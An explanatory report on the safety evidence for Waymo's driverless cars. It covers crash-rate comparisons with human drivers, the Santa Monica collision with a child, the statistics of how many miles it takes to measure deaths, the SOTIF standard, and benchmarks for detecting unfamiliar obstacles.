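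Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a rough interval of 60 to 76%. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The IIHS results vary more between cities. Waymo crashed 76% less often than humans in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco, and 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own page reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest in any city. Neither page explains the wide gap between the two San Francisco figures. The studies cover different years and outcomes, and Waymo's weighting may have raised the human crash rate there if its cars drive mostly in the busiest districts.

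The IIHS analysis is independent, but the data are not. The crash reports came from the companies and the mileage came from Waymo.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, on which the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo. Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human-driven cars in general. Compared with recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

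### Objections to the human benchmark

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares expensive new cars with an average fleet full of old cars and distracted drivers, so the result mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. The Swiss Re figures for newer cars counter much of this objection, and so do figures on Waymo's page. According to that page, emergency braking halves rear-end striking crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce the total by only about 12%.

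Distracted and drunk drivers are harder to exclude from the human benchmark, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a sober, careful friend would want Waymo compared with drivers like the friend. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current road safety. This is reasonable, but it is a lower standard than most people have in mind when they hear "safer than a human".

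It is possible to test how much the result depends on these choices:

- Without the correction for unreported injury crashes, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles and the reduction from 82% to 74%.
- San Francisco has 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the expected human injury crashes. Without it, the reduction is about 73%.
- If careful drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's reduction against them would be 64%, or 48% without the reporting correction as well.

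The advantage shrinks under each assumption but doesn't disappear.

Road type is a more serious limit. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had too few miles on them, so it doesn't show how the cars handle the construction closures that led California to bar them from freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo suspends service in some storms while human drivers keep driving. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

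The most impressive row of the table has two smaller problems. It is based on three crashes, so a few more would change the result substantially. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only if the police classified it that way in their report. When Waymo can't get the report in time, it marks the case as unknown, so the true count could be higher than three.

Critics sometimes cite raw crash counts, such as Infobae's figure of 797 reported Waymo crashes in six months, which includes minor contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

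Infobae also reports Koopman's criticism that aggregate safety figures can work as public relations and play down unusual failures. The figures count only crashes, so they do leave out most of what went wrong with Waymo's cars in 2025 and 2026, such as passing stopped school buses and blocking ambulances.

### Whether the results apply to other companies

Waymo is the only one of these companies that publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA. This comparison can only show which crashes are relatively common for each kind of driver, and a dangerous fleet could have the same mix as a safe one.

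Some older evidence suggests that crash rates differ between companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless fleets in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. Waymo's fleet had driven only about a million miles and Cruise's about three-quarters of a million, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, there is no good reason to expect companies with different sensors, software and operating rules to be equally safe. Waymo's record is evidence that a driverless service can have a low injury rate, but not that Tesla's service has one.

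### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries and walked to the pavement. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

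Waymo said its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the software's quick reaction spared her a much worse injury.

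The model starts with the human also travelling at 17 mph when the child appears, though, so it compares reactions but not the choice of speed beforehand. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might already have been going slower.

If the Waymo car had been travelling at 16 mph instead of 17 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped just as it reached her. For a given braking force, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. The car had room to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 17² − 6² = 253, which is roughly 16², so it had roughly the distance needed to stop from 16 mph.

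By the same reasoning, an attentive human driver would have had to be going at about 12 mph or less to stop in time. This assumes that the driver and the software both brake at 8 m/s², in which case Waymo's figures imply that the driver starts braking about a quarter of a second after the software does. These estimates are rough, because the child was moving too and a slower car would have met her at a different point in her path.

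Waymo's claim and the criticism can both be true. The car probably reacted better than a person would have at the same speed, but a person who had slowed to 12 mph would probably have done better than the car. The model can't show whether ordinary careful drivers slow that much outside a school.

Waymo's pedestrian crash rate reflects the speeds its cars choose as well as how fast they react. The cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, which suggests that they generally approach pedestrians sensibly. But the figures do not separate out streets near schools at drop-off time, where children are more likely to run into the road.

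NHTSA opened an investigation within a week. It is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution", according to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*. Blad reported that this includes how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools during drop-off and pick-up, whether they keep to posted limits, and what they do after an impact. The NTSB is also investigating, according to Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026). Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by November 2026.

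### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

The United States has about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Because deaths are this rare, even a dangerous fleet can drive for a long time without killing anyone. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long in *Driving to safety*, a paper from the research organisation RAND.

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of no deaths in *n* miles is then e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

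e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Driving *n* miles without a death is evidence that a fleet's death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. For that bound to match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* must be about 275 million (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). Each death raises the number of miles required.

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million |
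|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ *n* | 711 million |

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If a robotaxi fleet caused half as many deaths per mile as people do, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the first row, but this doesn't establish that its cars match humans on deaths. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and publishes no separate count, so its page doesn't show whether any deaths occurred in those miles. The company also says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The national rate of 1.09 includes freeways and country roads, so the figure for city streets will be different.

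*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. A fleet would need only about 4 million injury-free miles to show that it matches that injury rate, which is why Waymo can make firm claims about injuries.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. But it drives these miles in commercial service, with the public in and around the cars, so the evidence arrives after the decision to release them.

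### What happens to the evidence when the software changes

The formula assumes that one unchanging driver covered all the miles, but Waymo pools every mile since it began driverless service, across many software versions and several generations of hardware. Waymo says splitting the data would leave too little in each part for a clear result, and notes that safety researchers also pool data on different manufacturers' braking systems.

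That is fair for judging the programme as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the software in the cars today. If a release stays in service for ten weeks and covers 40 million miles with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is 3 ÷ 40 million, or 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate. Injury crashes would give an earlier warning. Waymo's current rate implies about 27 of them over that distance, so a release that doubled the number would stand out.

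A fault that rarely injures anyone would not show up in either figure. The software release that caused the school-bus failures reached the fleet in 2025, when the crash record from earlier miles already looked excellent.

Engineers already have evidence about a new release from simulation, track tests and supervised driving, and most of its code may be unchanged from the previous version. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects to RAND's approach for this reason. It argues that the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence a developer already had. The answer depends heavily on how confident the developer was beforehand.

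For example, suppose a sound release would cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and a flawed one would cause 5. If earlier testing left a 1% chance of a flaw, 40 million miles without a death would reduce that chance to about 0.2%. If testing left a 30% chance, the same miles would reduce it only to about 7%. Most of the difference comes from the quality of the earlier tests, which the public can't see.

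### Many hazards, each of them rare

A pickup towed backwards at an angle is extremely rare, as Waymo said, but there are so many kinds of rare events that a large fleet encounters one or another all the time.

The calculations below use invented numbers. Suppose there are four groups of hazards. Groups with rarer hazards contain more kinds of them, so a car meets some hazard from each group once every 10,000 miles.

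| A car meets each kind once in | Kinds in the group | Share still unmet after 27 million miles | Share still unmet after 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million miles | 1,000 | 7% | 0% |
| 100 million miles | 10,000 | 76% | 7% |
| 1 billion miles | 100,000 | 97% | 76% |

After 27 million miles, the fleet encounters a new kind of hazard about once every 5,500 miles. After 270 million miles, it still encounters one about every 12,000 miles, so driving ten times as far only roughly halves the rate.

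Because the fleet has grown, the number of strange incidents can rise even while the rate per mile falls. At 4 million miles a week, one surprise every 12,000 miles comes to more than 300 a week. The software will handle most of them, since a car can steer around an unfamiliar object, such as a sofa. If it mishandles one in a hundred, the company has about three new kinds of failure every week, some of which end up on video.

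How quickly surprises actually become less frequent depends on how many rare kinds there are, which nobody knows. The table's cutoff of one in a billion miles is arbitrary.

### Hazards that arise without a fault

The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a dead sensor or a programming error. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, which covers cars that are dangerous even when every part works as designed. The standard calls its subject "safety of the intended functionality", usually shortened to SOTIF.

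The standard attributes such a hazard to a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in what the system can do, and a triggering condition is the situation that turns this weakness into dangerous behaviour. In the Phoenix pole crash, the insufficiency was a damage score that was far too low, and the trigger was an alley where the map had no hard edge in front of the pole. Either could exist for years without causing harm if the other were absent.

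Scenarios fall into four groups, depending on whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers address known hazards by improving the software or restricting where and when the car may drive, as Waymo did with flooded roads. They must also search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and keep watching for hazards once the cars are in service.

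The SOTIF standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention to a Level 2 system, but not deliberate attacks. It therefore applies to a stop sign that the weather has worn away, but adversarial stickers on a stop sign are a cybersecurity problem.

Engineers cannot easily tell when to stop searching for new kinds of difficult encounters. A statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. This chance is about equal to the share of past encounters whose kind has appeared exactly once. If engineers have logged 1,000 difficult encounters and 120 of them were the only ones of their kind, about 12% of future encounters will be of kinds not yet logged. The estimate depends on how people sort encounters into kinds, and it does not measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

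ISO 21448 lets developers choose their own safety targets. It doesn't specify a number of test miles or an acceptable rate of harm, so two companies can both follow it and put cars with very different risks on the road. It is useful mostly because it requires developers to write down what they considered, which gives regulators a record to check after a failure.

### Detecting obstacles that were not in the training data

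Searching for unknown hazards would matter less if cars could reliably avoid objects they weren't trained to recognize. A conventional detector is trained on a fixed list of object types, such as cars, pedestrians and cones, and has no category for a wardrobe that has fallen onto the road.

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well detectors find unusual objects in 1,500 real driving scenes, with about four such objects per scene from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. This is a very poor score, but it does not mean that they completely missed 87% of the objects, because the measure also penalises boxes that fit an object badly. A detector designed to find unknown objects was also unreliable. Newer models, particularly vision-language models, may well do much better because they have learned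 from a far wider range of images.

Another approach is to mark every patch of the road that doesn't look like road, without identifying the object. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for this that includes photographs of unexpected objects lying on roads. Progress on this narrower task was rapid, and by 2023 the best methods had an average precision above 90% on those photographs.

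Even software that scores well can raise too many false alarms for driving. Suppose the road fills 500,000 pixels of a camera image and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Each frame would then have 500 wrongly flagged pixels, while a suitcase 60 metres away might cover only about 300. Requiring flagged pixels to form a clump and persist over several frames would remove most of the errors but would add some delay. Lidar helps more because it measures an object's height regardless of its appearance.

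The planner also needs an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. That estimate was wrong in the Phoenix pole crash, and a detector that labels an object only as "unknown" provides little information for making it. These benchmarks also score still images. For a car on the road, a more useful test would measure how far ahead of an obstacle the car begins to brake and how often it brakes when nothing is there.
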